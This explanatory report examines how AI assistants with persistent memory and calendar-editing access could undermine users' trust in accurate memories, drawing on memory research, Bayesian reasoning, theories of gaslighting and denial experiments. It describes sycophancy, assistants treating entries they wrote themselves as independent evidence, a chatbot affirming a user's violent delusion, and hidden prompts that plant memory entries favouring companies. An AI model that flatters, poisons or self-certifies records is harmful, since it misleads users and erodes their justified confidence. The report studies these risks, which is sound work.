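# How AI systems could erode a user's confidence in their own memory and records

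## What memory confidence is and what AI assistants store

Memory confidence is a person's trust in their own memory, either of one event or in general. People have long supported it with external stores, meaning anything outside the head that they rely on to remember, such as a list, a diary or a calendar. AI assistants like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot are a recent kind of external store. They keep information about a user between conversations and, with the right permissions, can also change the user's other records.

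Suppose a user agrees to deliver work to a client on 14 March and mentions this to an assistant. Weeks later, the user asks the assistant to confirm the date. The user correctly remembers 14 March, but the assistant says the deadline was 21 March and displays a calendar entry for that day. The entry looks like independent evidence, but the assistant created it from the same wrong information it used to answer. If the user accepts the later date, they will deliver a week late and may be slower to trust their own memory next time.

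### Recollection, belief and distrust

Remembering is reconstructive, meaning that a person rebuilds an event from surviving traces, general knowledge of how such events go, and whatever cues are at hand. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in three stages, following the psychologist Hartmut Blank. First, a cue activates a memory trace. The person then checks the result against internal evidence and against external evidence such as photographs or other people's accounts. Finally, the person decides whether and how to report it. An AI assistant's answer or calendar entry comes in at the checking stage, so it can change the outcome without altering the trace.

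The check produces belief in occurrence, the judgment that the event really happened. This differs from recollection, which is the experience of remembering the event, with its images and details. People can firmly believe that they had a first birthday party without recollecting any of it. They can also recollect an event vividly but no longer believe that it took place, which psychologists call a nonbelieved memory. In the research that Zhang and colleagues review, perceptual detail and emotional intensity predicted how strongly people recollected an event but not how strongly they believed it had happened, while plausibility predicted belief but not recollection. Contradiction from other people also shifts belief more easily than it shifts recollection. In the deadline case, the most likely first effect is therefore that the user still remembers settling on the 14th but concludes that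 this must be a mistake.

Memory distrust is broader because it concerns how well a person thinks their memory works in general. Gudjonsson and MacKeith coined the term for people who came to doubt their memories profoundly after improper questioning in criminal investigations. Researchers now use separate questionnaires to measure two kinds of distrust, which are suspecting that one has forgotten real events and suspecting that one remembers events that never happened. The deadline dispute could increase either kind, since the user might think "I forgot that we moved it" or "I must have made up the 14th."

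People who score high on memory distrust report more nonbelieved memories. When they suspect an error, they are also more inclined to use easy but less reliable checks, such as asking someone else. These findings are correlations, and Zhang and colleagues point out that lasting memory distrust is also correlated with actual memory performance, so the findings do not establish that distrust causes either pattern. Still, asking an assistant is about as easy as a check can be, and users who already doubt their memory may ask most often.

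Whether doubt is a harm depends on whether the memory is right:

| | The person trusts the memory | The person doubts the memory |
|---|---|---|
| The memory is accurate | Warranted confidence | Unwarranted doubt (the harm at issue here) |
| The memory is inaccurate | False memory, held with confidence | Healthy doubt |

The user who remembers 14 March starts in the top left cell, and the assistant's contradiction moves them to the right. A user who comes to remember agreeing on the 21st suffers a different harm and ends up in the bottom left. Either harm can happen without the other. Someone can lose confidence in the 14th without replacing it with another date, or can accept the 21st as a fact without remembering anything about it.

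The bottom right cell is the case where a good external store helps the user. If the client's email does name 21 March and the user has misremembered, an assistant that points to the email can correct the mistake. Blank regards the gap between recollection and belief as a product of normal, healthy monitoring, in which people weigh what they recollect against what else they know. An assistant that never contradicted users would leave all their false memories uncorrected. Doubt becomes a problem when it exceeds what the evidence warrants. How much doubt is warranted depends on how often the memory and the record are each wrong, and on whether the record has an independent source, which an entry written by the assistant lacks.

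### How assistant memory works

A language model does not by itself carry information from one conversation to the next. Developers add a memory system, which saves notes about the user, usually as short pieces of text, and gives some of them back to the model later. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test of such systems, divides this work into four steps, and a detail such as a deadline could go wrong at any of them.

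1. Extraction: the system picks facts out of the conversation and writes them down as entries. It might take "21 March" from a sentence about some other piece of work.
2. Updating: the system changes or deletes entries as new information arrives. If the client first proposed the 21st and then settled on the 14th, the older date might stay in place.
3. Retrieval: when the user asks a question, the system looks for entries that bear on it. It might fetch the deadline of another project.
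4. Answering: the model receives the question together with the retrieved entries and composes a reply. It can still give the wrong date when the entry in front of it is right.

Let D be the dialogue, E extraction, U updating, R retrieval and A the model. The stored memory is M = U(E(D)), and the answer to a question q is A(R(M, q), q). The answer depends on D only through M, so unless the product can also search old conversations, the model answers from its notes about what the user wrote rather than from the user's own words. A user has trouble diagnosing a mistake because a failure in any of the four steps can produce the same wrong date.

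Chen and colleagues use the term "memory hallucination" for fabricated, wrong, conflicting or missing information in the memory store. In one of their examples, which is similar to the deadline case, an assistant congratulates a user and recalls that the friends Linda and Mark had given support. The user replies by thanking "Linda and Joseph", but the system saves the assistant's mistaken "Mark" instead of the correct name the user had just given. Across the systems they tested, errors tended to arise and accumulate during extraction and updating, and then carry over into answers.

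Users ask for few of the memory entries that AI assistants store. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, now an old model. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the entries without being asked. Users are unlikely to have checked entries they never requested.

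Retrieval has become harder as assistants draw on more than conversations. Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets Gemini consult a user's Gmail, Photos and other Google apps. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) states that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed what the model can take in at once by orders of magnitude, so the system must choose what to show it. The same document lists known faults. The model may treat a future application deadline as past. It may assume that a confirmation email means the user attended an event, and miss a later cancellation. It sometimes overlooks a user's corrections.

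### When the assistant can also edit records

An assistant that can only read a calendar may misreport it, but the user can open the calendar and check. If the assistant can also edit the calendar, that check is weaker, because the assistant may have written the entry the user is looking at.

Ordinary AI products can already edit users' text. The July 2026 entry in Google's *Release Notes* (2026) describes a Gemini feature for Mac computers that inserts text at the user's cursor and can rewrite highlighted passages. Claude's memory extends to Cowork, an Anthropic product that users can give whole tasks, such as drafting an update for a manager. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Cowork tasks that run in the cloud can use what Claude stores from chats, and what comes up in those tasks carries back into chat.

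An assistant that both reads and writes a user's records can later treat its own error as evidence. Suppose it extracts the wrong date, the 21st, and writes it into the calendar. Later, without any further fault, it reads the calendar as one of its sources and finds the 21st there. The error now appears to come from a reliable source, and even an accurate citation would point to the calendar.

### What users can see, correct and delete

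By late 2026, all the main assistants gave users some control over stored information, but the controls differ in ways that matter when a date is disputed.

ChatGPT provides a memory summary, which the user can correct by typing a change or highlighting the faulty text. Below an answer, it may also list the chats, files or emails that contributed to it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the summary can leave out details and that the listed sources may not show everything that shaped a response. Information that ChatGPT derives from past chats can also change over time as the system reassesses what is most useful to keep.

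Claude sorts its memory into topics, and Anthropic states that everything Claude remembers appears in that list. Users can open, edit or delete each topic. When Claude refers to an earlier conversation, it adds a link to the original chat. This link is the most useful control in a case like the deadline because it leads back to the user's own words. Anthropic's example of memory also involves a deadline. The user mentions that it has moved, and the next conversation starts from the new date, which is convenient but also creates the risk.

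Google added a comparable page to Gemini in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that users can edit or remove details there and view a history of changes. Officially the page is for adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan, but Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere. Before the page was added, users could ask Gemini what it remembered, but Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, found this method inconsistent and often incomplete. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, explains that Gemini also tries to show which connected sources it used so that users can verify an answer. However, the label indicating that an answer drew on saved information is sometimes wrong, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

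Users of the consumer version of Copilot see what the assistant has stored by asking it. Microsoft tells them to type "What do you know about me?" and to repeat the question after a change to confirm that it took effect, so they rely on the assistant's own answers to check its memory. Copilot for work accounts has a separate list of saved memories, where users can delete entries one by one. Microsoft says this version also merges related memories and updates outdated ones automatically.

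In ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memories that came from it. A user who wants the information removed for privacy may have to delete those memories separately. The problem is worse when a memory is disputed, because the assistant's version can remain after the conversation that would have corrected it is gone. Google warns that after a user changes or deletes something in a connected app, Gemini's responses may not reflect the change until days later. A user who corrects a date in the calendar could go on hearing the old one.

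To settle the deadline dispute, a user needs to know who wrote the entry, when, and what it replaced. ChatGPT offers version history for saved memories on some plans, and Gemini has a history of changes. But both companies hold those histories on their own systems, and a history of the assistant's memory doesn't show changes to the calendar. In Claude's team and enterprise plans, the organisation's audit log does not record individual members' edits to memory. Most of these controls are for privacy, letting users see what the company knows about them and remove it. It is less clear that they were built to help a user prove the assistant wrong.

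### Three routes to harm and two targets

An assistant can undermine an accurate memory in three ways. The simplest is by making a mistake, such as giving a wrong date, when nobody intended the error and nothing in the system favours the wrong date over the right one.

The second route is optimization. Developers tune a system towards a measure such as user ratings or continued use, and behaviour that scores well turns out to harm the user's confidence. The best-known example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. Columbia Journalism Review cites a paper in *Science* in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to return to the models that gave them. A sycophantic assistant would agree with the user who remembers 14 March, so it is more likely to entrench false memories than to shake true ones. But if the user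 already sounds unsure and asks "it was the 21st, wasn't it?", the same assistant may agree with the doubt. A system tuned for repeated use might also, in principle, score better when users consult it instead of trusting themselves, but this needs separate evidence.

The third is deliberate misuse, in which an outsider, a person with access to the account, or the operator of the service plants or alters information so that the assistant will mislead the user. Outsiders have already tried to plant entries. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers identified more than fifty prompts from 31 companies, hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons, that instructed assistants to remember those companies as trusted sources or to recommend their products first. The prompts didn't concern anyone's past, but planting a false deadline would also require adding an entry that the user never made.

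Each route can affect the user's own memory or the records outside it. An assistant that states the wrong date for a deadline may make the user doubt their memory, but the calendar is still correct, so a careful user can check it. If the assistant instead changes the calendar, the record itself becomes wrong, perhaps long before the user thinks about the deadline again. A careful user is then worse off than a careless one, because checking the calendar makes them doubt their memory.

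## When a conflicting record should lower trust in a memory

A user who remembers a date as 14 March but finds 21 March in the calendar has to decide how far to trust each. Psychologists have described how people make this decision, and probability theory gives a standard for how much confidence in the memory the user should lose. By that standard, losing some confidence is reasonable even when the memory is right.

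### Where an assistant enters the act of remembering

In *Remembering*, Blank (2009) links the last two of his three stages of remembering, validating a memory and then reporting it, to different kinds of social influence. Informational influence, where a person takes what others say as evidence, mostly affects what the person believes about the past, while normative influence, where the person goes along with what others expect, mostly affects what they say about it.

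An assistant can influence retrieval and reporting as well as supply evidence for validation. A reminder such as "two weeks until the 21st" may cue the user to remember the conversation in which the client first proposed the 21st instead of the one that settled on the 14th. At the reporting stage, a user who still believes the date is the 14th may type "fine, the 21st" just to move on. The assistant's memory system may then record the 21st as a date the user confirmed, and the assistant can cite that record as evidence the next time the question comes up.

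People validate a memory afresh each time they recall it. Zhang and colleagues point out that their judgement of it can therefore change substantially as new information arrives, and that they may retract earlier reports, including allegations of abuse. This flexibility could also help a user who has wrongly stopped believing that the date was 14 March, if the client's email turns up later. It helps most if the user still has the recollection itself. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023), in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, consider a surviving recollection the more promising explanation of what happens when someone denies that a real event took place.

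### Weighing the memory against the record

Blank's account describes where outside evidence comes in but not how much weight it deserves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can answer that for a simple version of the deadline case. Suppose that only two dates are possible and that they were equally likely at the outset. Suppose also that the memory and the record err independently, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other no more likely. Let m be the probability that the memory is right and r the probability that the record is right. When the two conflict, the probability that the remembered date is correct is

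P = m(1 − r) / [m(1 − r) + (1 − m)r]

The top line is the chance that the memory is right and the record wrong. The bottom line adds the chance of the reverse.

If a memory is right 90 percent of the time and a record is right 95 percent of the time, the probability P that the memory is right when they conflict is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32 percent. The user should lean towards the 21st, the date in the record. If the record is right only 75 percent of the time, P is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075), or 75 percent, and the user should keep to the remembered date, the 14th, while allowing for a real chance of error. Under these assumptions, the more reliable source is always more likely to be right, and P is 50 percent when the two are equally reliable.

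A record's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often it is right when it conflicts with a memory. The record that is right 95 percent of the time is wrong in almost a third of its conflicts with the memory that is right 90 percent of the time, because in most of the cases the record gets right, the memory agrees. Even so, a user who always followed the record would be right more often than one who always followed memory, and would sometimes abandon an accurate memory for good reasons.

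The accuracy rates have to fit the particular memory and record. Someone who has good reason to be 98 percent sure of this memory, perhaps because the 14th was also a friend's birthday, should still be 72 percent sure after it conflicts with the better record. The record's rate is harder to judge, because a user would need to know how often this assistant gets this kind of entry right. Its general reputation for accuracy may be a poor guide to the accuracy of its notes on one person's deadlines.

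### Counting one source twice

Suppose the assistant says 21 March, and the user then checks the calendar and finds the same date. If the user treats these as two independent records, each right 95 percent of the time, the error and accuracy rates in the formula are both squared. The probability that the remembered date is right becomes 0.9 × 0.05² / (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95²), or about 2.4 percent, down from 32 percent with one record.

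If the assistant wrote the calendar entry from the same stored date, the entry would read 21 March whether the true deadline was the 14th or the 21st. It is therefore not new evidence for either date, and the right figure is still 32 percent.

Users often don't know who wrote an entry. The next table shows how much confidence a user should keep in the remembered date, depending on how likely the entry is to be a copy. It assumes that an entry that isn't a copy comes from an independent source that is right 95 percent of the time.

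| Chance that the calendar entry copies the assistant's answer | Probability that 14 March is right |
|---|---|
| Certain | 32% |
| One in two | 20% |
| One in ten | 6.7% |
| None | 2.4% |

Even a one-in-ten suspicion of copying almost triples the memory's standing.

Considering only two possible dates understates the effect of double counting. With thirty possible dates, and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, a single conflicting record leaves the probability that the memory is correct at about 31 percent, almost the same as with two dates. Counting that record twice lowers the probability to below 0.1 percent, because it treats the record as two independent sources, which would rarely give the same wrong date by chance.

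The same mistake can also make a user trust a memory too much. Suppose the user tells the assistant that the deadline is the 14th, and the assistant repeats this a week later. If the user treats the reply as independent confirmation from a source that is right 95 percent of the time, their confidence will rise from 90 percent to 99.4 percent, even though the assistant only repeated what they had said. If the memory was false, the user is now much harder to correct. The remedy for both errors is a source that the assistant did not write, such as the independent logs examined later.

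### How repeated contradictions wear down trust

The calculations above keep the user's trust in their own memory fixed at 90 percent. But repeated contradictions, such as a series of disputes about dates, could lower that trust and lead to memory distrust.

A Beta distribution can represent a person's uncertain estimate of how reliable their memory is. Beta(a, b) works like a tally, where a is the number of memories that proved right and b is the number that proved wrong, and its mean is a / (a + b). A user who starts at Beta(18, 2) has a mean trust of 18/20, or 0.9. Each contradiction that the user accepts as their own mistake adds one to b. After ten such contradictions, the user is at Beta(18, 12), with a mean of 18/30, or 0.6.

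That arithmetic is the same no matter who was wrong. If the assistant made all ten mistakes, the correct tally is Beta(28, 2), with a mean of 0.93, so the user should have ended up trusting their memory slightly more.

Falling trust also makes each later contradiction more persuasive. When trust was 0.9, the user had good reason to believe their memory over a record that was right 75 percent of the time. After five accepted errors, trust is 18/25, or 0.72, and the same record is now more likely to be correct than the memory. At 0.6, the remembered date has only a 33 percent chance of being correct if that record contradicts it, and a 7 percent chance if the record is right 95 percent of the time.

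This user makes two mistakes. The first is blaming their memory for every conflict. When a memory that is right 90 percent of the time conflicts with a record that is right 95 percent of the time, the memory is wrong in 68 percent of cases. Against the weaker record, it is wrong in only 25 percent. The second mistake is ignoring the times when memory and record agree. At 90 and 95 percent accuracy, they disagree about 14 times in every 100, so ten conflicts would normally be accompanied by about 61 agreements, and the memory is right in nearly all of those. A user who counted the agreements and divided the blame correctly would still estimate their memory's accuracy at about 90 percent. But agreements are easy to overlook, because a calendar that shows the expected date gives no one a reason to think about their memory.

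Experiments can test how closely people follow this model. Zhang and colleagues found that one round of false feedback changed how cautiously people answered a later memory test, but their checks did not confirm the expected change in how much people said they distrusted their memory. Distrust may build more slowly than one unit per contradiction, or people may change how they answer before they change their opinion of their memory.

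How much a user should trust a memory also depends on what the assistant says. *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (Spear, 2019) uses a distinction from the philosophy of knowledge between two kinds of reason for giving up a belief. A rebutting defeater makes the belief likely to be false, while an undercutting defeater takes away the grounds for holding it. The assistant gives a rebutting defeater when it says "The deadline is the 21st" and an undercutting one when it says "You often mix up dates". The second statement lowers m for every date the user remembers, without favouring any particular date.

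Telling someone that their memory is unreliable can be fair. Spear gives the example of a close friend who points out that someone has been misremembering things lately and may be showing early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Following the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, he holds that trusting one's own faculties is rational by default, because any attempt to prove that they work would rely on those same faculties, but that evidence can defeat this trust. A user who has come to doubt their memory therefore can't resolve the doubt by trying harder to remember. They need to check their memory against something else, and the most readily available source may be a calendar that the assistant edits.

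### Whether a system without motives can gaslight

The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*. In the 1944 film, Gregory secretly searches the attic for jewels, and the lamp he uses there dims the gaslights in the rest of the house. When his wife Paula notices, he tells her she is imagining it. He also makes it look as if she has hidden or stolen household objects, then treats her inability to remember doing so as proof that her memory is failing. Gregory controls both what Paula is told and the physical evidence she could check it against. An assistant that both answers questions about a calendar and edits it has the same two kinds of control.

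According to Spear, the gaslighter tries to convince the victim that her judgment is unreliable in general, then relies on that conclusion to win particular disputes. Likewise, in the erosion model, once trust has dropped from 0.9 to 0.6, much weaker evidence is enough to win a dispute.

Gregory has a motive, and philosophers disagree about whether gaslighting requires one. The philosopher Kate Abramson defined it in 2014 as emotional manipulation in which someone "tries (consciously or not)" to make another person feel that her perceptions, memories or beliefs are utterly without grounds (quoted in Manne 2023, *Moral Gaslighting*). On Abramson's account, gaslighters cannot bear the possibility of being challenged, and they get their way through open or implied threats, such as ending a relationship. The aim may be unconscious, but a person must have it; as she writes in her 2024 book, "people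 gaslight, social structures don't" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, *On Gaslighting*).

Spear thinks Abramson underrates evidence and credibility. He argues that threats can make a victim comply, but that she will lower her opinion of her own judgment only if she thinks the gaslighter sees the situation better than she does. He still holds that gaslighting requires the aim of undermining her. On either account, an assistant without aims cannot gaslight anyone, but a person who uses it to plant false entries can.

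Manne thinks this requirement is too strong. In one of her examples, a woman suspects that her partner has started drinking again. He denies it, tells her that her lack of trust is putting his recovery at risk, and months later admits that she was right. He acted out of shame and had no plan to destroy her judgment. Manne concludes that gaslighting can be unintentional and can even come from social structures. In her view, all cases of gaslighting make people feel morally or rationally defective for having beliefs or feelings to which they are entitled. Because of the entitlement condition, an assistant that corrects a false memory by pointing to the client's email isn't gaslighting. On Manne's view, a system without motives could gaslight a user, but it would have to make the user feel defective, and a wrong date alone is unlikely to do that.

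Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, offers a more exact test. In simplified form, speaker A gaslights listener B about a claim when four conditions hold:

1. A intentionally communicates the claim to B.
2. B knows, and A is in a position to know, that the claim, if true, would give B good reason to doubt their own competence in some area.
3. A does not know the claim to be true, and does not know that B lacks the competence.
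4. B gives A's word significant weight.

A need not intend to undermine B. Kirk-Giannini used to require that the competence be basic, such as seeing colours. He dropped that requirement after the philosopher Scott Hill described a case in which colleagues tell a woman that women cannot do advanced statistical reasoning. His test is now how strongly the claim counts against the listener's competence. One slip in a difficult sum is weak evidence that someone is bad at arithmetic, but mistaking the colour of a large vase in good light suggests a problem with their eyesight.

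Remembering a date is more like the sum. Someone whose memory is right 90 percent of the time should expect one error in ten, and in the erosion model, accepting a single error lowers the user's trust in their memory only from 0.90 to 0.86. "The deadline is the 21st" therefore fails the second condition, while "you keep getting dates wrong" could meet it. Ten separate contradictions are harder to classify, because they amount to a strong challenge only when taken together, and the definition applies to one claim at a time.

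The first condition is the main obstacle to applying the test to software. A language model produces the sentence, but it may not intend to communicate anything. Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, locates gaslighting in emotional address from one person to another. An assistant's messages take the form of such an address, but there is no person behind them. The website of the psychologist Robin Stern describes gaslighting behaviour in a journalist's two-hour conversation with Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but not an abusive gaslighting relationship, which would involve a need for control and a power dynamic.

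The user faces the choice that Spear describes, between trusting their own judgment and trusting a source they regard as reliable. The choice is easier in one respect when the source is an AI assistant, because the user loses little by concluding that software has made a mistake. In Gaslight, Paula cannot conclude that Gregory is lying without losing her marriage. If an assistant makes users doubt their memory, it must be mainly because it seems accurate and checking elsewhere takes effort.

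### When the external store is part of the mind

Bayes' rule treats the memory and the record as two sources. *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that a record can be part of a person's memory. In their example, Inga and Otto are each going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of his mind because it does for him what Inga's memory does for her.

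In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) treats the integration of a store of information with a person's thinking as a matter of degree. The store is more closely integrated the more accessible, trusted and personalised it is, and the more the person uses it without noticing. Otto's notebook is closely integrated, much more so than a metro map that a tourist uses for a weekend.

If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, someone who changes the address in it has altered his memory as well as lied to him. A critic can reply that Otto merely reads his notebook, as he might read a street sign, and that tampering with it is ordinary deception. Otto ends up on the wrong street either way, but treating the notebook as part of his memory makes the tampering a more serious wrong and would justify protecting such records more strictly than other property.

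Tampering also affects Otto differently from the user with the deadline. That user still remembers 14 March, so a changed calendar conflicts with their memory and may make them doubt themselves. Otto has no other memory to compare with the page, so he comes to believe something false without losing any confidence. Users who stop trying to remember dates because the assistant does it for them become more like Otto, and will notice fewer contradictions, including ones that should have alerted them to a bad record.

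Otto's notebook at least stays as he left it. The philosopher Robert Clowes imagined a Cloud-Otto, who relies on an app to remember his favourite places in New York. For commercial reasons, an upgrade replaces free subscribers' own lists with a general top-ten list. Otto doesn't notice and keeps visiting the places listed, believing they are his favourites.

### Osler's argument that people can hallucinate with AI

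In a 2026 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, Osler extends these cases to chatbots. She argues that people who routinely rely on a chatbot to remember and make sense of their lives can come to hallucinate *with* it, because the false memory or belief arises in a process that spans the person and the chatbot. People usually describe AI as hallucinating *at* its users, by giving them false information. Osler uses "hallucination" loosely and accepts that "delusion" fits most of her examples better.

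In some of her cases, the chatbot introduces the error. LLM-Otto asks his chatbot for his favourite places, and the list includes an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art". He searches Manhattan for the museum, which he "remembers" but cannot find. If the chatbot also shows him a generated picture of himself there, he might form a detailed memory of a visit that never happened.

In other cases the user supplies the error. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his Replika chatbot, "Sarai", that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. Osler argues that Sarai served both as a notebook for Chail's plans and as a companion whose agreement made his beliefs feel shared. This resembles a flattering version of the double-counting mistake, because Chail's own belief was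 repeated to him by what seemed to be someone else.

Chail and LLM-Otto end up with false beliefs, but neither loses confidence in a true one. Osler's reasoning suggests how that loss of confidence could happen. She writes that people rely on one another to check what is real, and that someone who denied seeing the mug in front of us would shake our sense of a shared world. If a chatbot's agreement carries social weight, its disagreement might too. But the two may not carry equal weight, because people could welcome a chatbot that agrees with them and dismiss one that doesn't.

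It is also unclear how much the idea of a shared process adds to the explanation. One could say more simply that the chatbot gave LLM-Otto false information and he believed it, and Osler grants that her practical lessons still hold for readers who prefer this description. But the two descriptions could lead to different predictions about how Otto reacts when he can't find the museum. If he regards the chatbot as an informant, the failure gives him reason to doubt it. If he regards it as his own memory, he may decide that he has forgotten the way and count this as another of his own errors. An experiment could test whether people who rely more heavily on an assistant also blame themselves more for its mistakes.

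Osler's evidence is mostly thought experiments and individual cases. The court case shows that a chatbot affirmed the delusions of a man clinicians judged psychotic, but not whether he would have acted without the chatbot. Osler herself calls its role in turning his delusion into action speculative.

She expects the problem to last because a chatbot gets its information about a user's life mainly from the user, and so has to build on the user's account. This reasoning fits a chatbot that has only the conversation to go on, but an assistant connected to email and a calendar can contradict the user because it has other sources.

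## Experiments that tell people their memories are wrong

In most experiments on memory and suggestion, researchers try to add something false to what people remember, such as jewellery that a burglar in a film never stole. In a smaller number, they tell people that something they remember did not happen. An assistant that contradicts the user's memory of 14 March does the same, so these experiments most closely resemble the harm this report describes.

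Early results were mixed, according to the review by Otgaar and colleagues. Researchers touched children aged four and ten, for example on the shoulder, and later told them that nobody had touched them. The children mostly kept to the truth. Adults who watched a film about a child's kidnapping were not swayed by a single suggestion that something in it had not occurred, but after repeated suggestions they left out things they had seen. False evidence could also change what children reported. After children had taken three pieces of clothing off a puppet, a researcher secretly put one back and told them they had removed only two, and a significant minority then reported two.

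Reports alone are hard to interpret, because a child who says "two" may believe it or may just be agreeing with an adult. In the denial experiments described next, participants therefore rated their recollection and belief separately.

### Denying what people did

*Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that first induced false memories. Twenty adults each copied 26 simple actions, such as clapping or saluting, on camera. After each participant left, the researcher filmed himself performing two more actions and edited the footage so that the participant seemed to be watching him. Two days later, participants saw the doctored film, and many came to believe that they had copied those actions too. About four hours later, the researcher told them which clips were fake.

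On an 8-point scale, average belief in the fake actions fell from 5.9 to 2.6, about the same level as for actions nobody had suggested. Memory ratings fell less, from 5.8 to 3.7, and stayed above those for unsuggested actions. For 30 percent of the fake actions, people now rated their memory at least two points higher than their belief.

The researcher in that last session was telling the truth, so the doubt was healthy. But participants' belief in actions they really had performed also fell, from 7.2 to 6.5, although nobody had questioned those actions. Clark and colleagues suggest that this could be ordinary fading over a few hours. Learning about two false memories could also have made people warier of their true ones. Every participant heard the correction, so the design cannot separate these explanations.

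Mazzoni, Clark and Nash (2014) used the same method to challenge true memories in *Disowned recollections*. Twenty-four adults copied 28 actions and two days later watched genuine clips of some of those actions. A few hours later, the researcher falsely told them that two of the clips were fake and that they had never performed the actions shown.

After the lie, participants believed less strongly in the two denied actions than in comparable actions that the researcher had left alone (d = 0.52, where d is the difference in standard deviations and 0.5 counts as medium). Their ratings of how well they remembered the actions did not differ significantly (d = 0.27). Participants rated their memory at least two points above their belief for 2 percent of the denied actions before the lie and 29 percent afterwards. They also rated 25 qualities of each memory, such as visual detail and the sense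 of reliving the event, and none reliably distinguished the memories they believed from those they did not.

The researcher's lie denied the action and also explained why participants seemed to remember it, since a fake film could have planted the memory. In Spear's terms, the denial was a rebutting defeater and the explanation was an undercutting one. An assistant could do something similar by telling the user, "You may be thinking of the client's other project." The film was real, so by taking it for a forgery, the participants rejected an accurate record as well as an accurate memory.

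A study of 24 people would usually miss an effect of 0.27, so this result doesn't establish that the lie had no effect on remembering. Saluting for twelve seconds in a series of 28 actions is also not very memorable, and Mazzoni and colleagues expect more striking experiences to be harder, though not impossible, to undermine. Participants could check their memories only with a researcher who appeared to know exactly what had happened, whereas the user with the deadline can look for the client's email.

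### Who gives way and who holds out

Averages hide large differences between people. *Defending and reducing belief in memories* (Scoboria, Otgaar and Mazzoni, 2018) examined these differences in two studies that disputed only correct memories. Students performed 24 actions, imagined 24 others and heard descriptions of another 24. A week later, they said which actions they had performed. When they correctly said they had performed an action, the researcher sometimes told them they had only imagined it.

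In the first study, with 45 students, the researcher disputed actions immediately after the student's answer. Belief in disputed actions averaged 5.5 on a 7-point scale, compared with 6.3 for undisputed ones. In the second study, with 85 students, the researcher left the room for ten minutes after the whole test, then came back and disputed four of the performed actions. Belief in these fell from 6.5 to 3.4.

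Scoboria and colleagues counted a memory as defended if belief in it stayed at the top of the scale and as reduced if belief was 4 or lower. Students defended 44 percent of disputed memories in the first study but only 21 percent in the second, while the share of reduced memories rose from 23 to 63 percent. The researchers suggest that a decision is easier to defend when it is only seconds old. An experimenter who returns after a break may also seem to have checked the answers against a record. If that impression makes people doubt their memories, an assistant that appears to look something up before disagreeing could be more persuasive than one that disagrees immediately.

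In the second study, 58 percent of students lowered their belief to some degree after every dispute, and 8 percent never did. Students' first responses predicted their later ones, so some people seem generally more likely to doubt a disputed memory. Before the dispute, students had also rated the memories they later defended as feeling more like reliving the event than the ones they gave up. This puts the user with the deadline at a disadvantage, because remembering a date involves little sense of reliving an event.

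The students may have been reasonable to give way. The recognition results imply that when they said they had performed an action, they were right about nine times in ten. If they thought the researcher's list was right 99 percent of the time, the formula in the previous section gives about an 8 percent chance that a student who disagreed with it was right. On average, students ended up only slightly below the middle of the belief scale, so if anything they trusted their memories more than the formula justifies. They were misled by a lie from a source they had good reason to trust. Experiments like this can show that people defer to such a source, but not that they defer too much.

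The second study also gives evidence on whether doubt spreads to other memories. In the final stage, the researcher brought up 16 actions and disputed half of them. Students' belief in the performed actions that the researcher did not dispute barely changed, from 6.57 to 6.54. Being told eight times in one sitting that they were wrong did not make students doubt their other memories, but they had rated those memories shortly before and may have repeated their earlier answers.

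### Whether the recollection survives

A surviving recollection would make it easier for the user to recover the right date, but recollection may hold up less well than the experiment by Mazzoni and colleagues suggests. In the second study by Scoboria and colleagues, it fell from 6.4 to 4.0, though belief fell more.

Wang, Smeets and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating Memory Associations Minimizes Avoidance Behavior*, found that false feedback reduced recollection and belief by similar amounts. They showed 52 students pictures, each followed by a particular patterned circle. The students later chose which of two circles went with each picture. For some pictures, the computer then named the wrong circle as the correct answer, and the experimenter added that the student had clearly seen the picture with that circle. The same false claim therefore seemed to come from two sources. Compared with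 pairs that received no feedback, recollection was lower by d = 0.71 and belief by d = 0.58, and the difference between the two effects was not significant.

Many of the memories were weak to begin with. Students chose the right circle only 60 to 67 percent of the time, when guessing would produce 50 percent. A picture paired with a pattern also gives people little to re-experience, which may be why recollection weakened so easily.

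| Experiment | People | Memories in dispute | Effect on belief | Effect on recollection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 20 | False, for actions | 5.9 to 2.6 (of 8) | 5.8 to 3.7 (of 8) |
| Mazzoni and colleagues | 24 | True, for actions | d = 0.52 | d = 0.27, not significant |
| Scoboria and colleagues, first study | 45 | True, for actions | d = 0.65 | d = 0.66 |
| Scoboria and colleagues, second study | 85 | True, for actions | 6.5 to 3.4 (of 7) | 6.4 to 4.0 (of 7) |
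| Wang and colleagues | 52 | Picture and circle pairs, often weakly learned | d = 0.58 | d = 0.71 |

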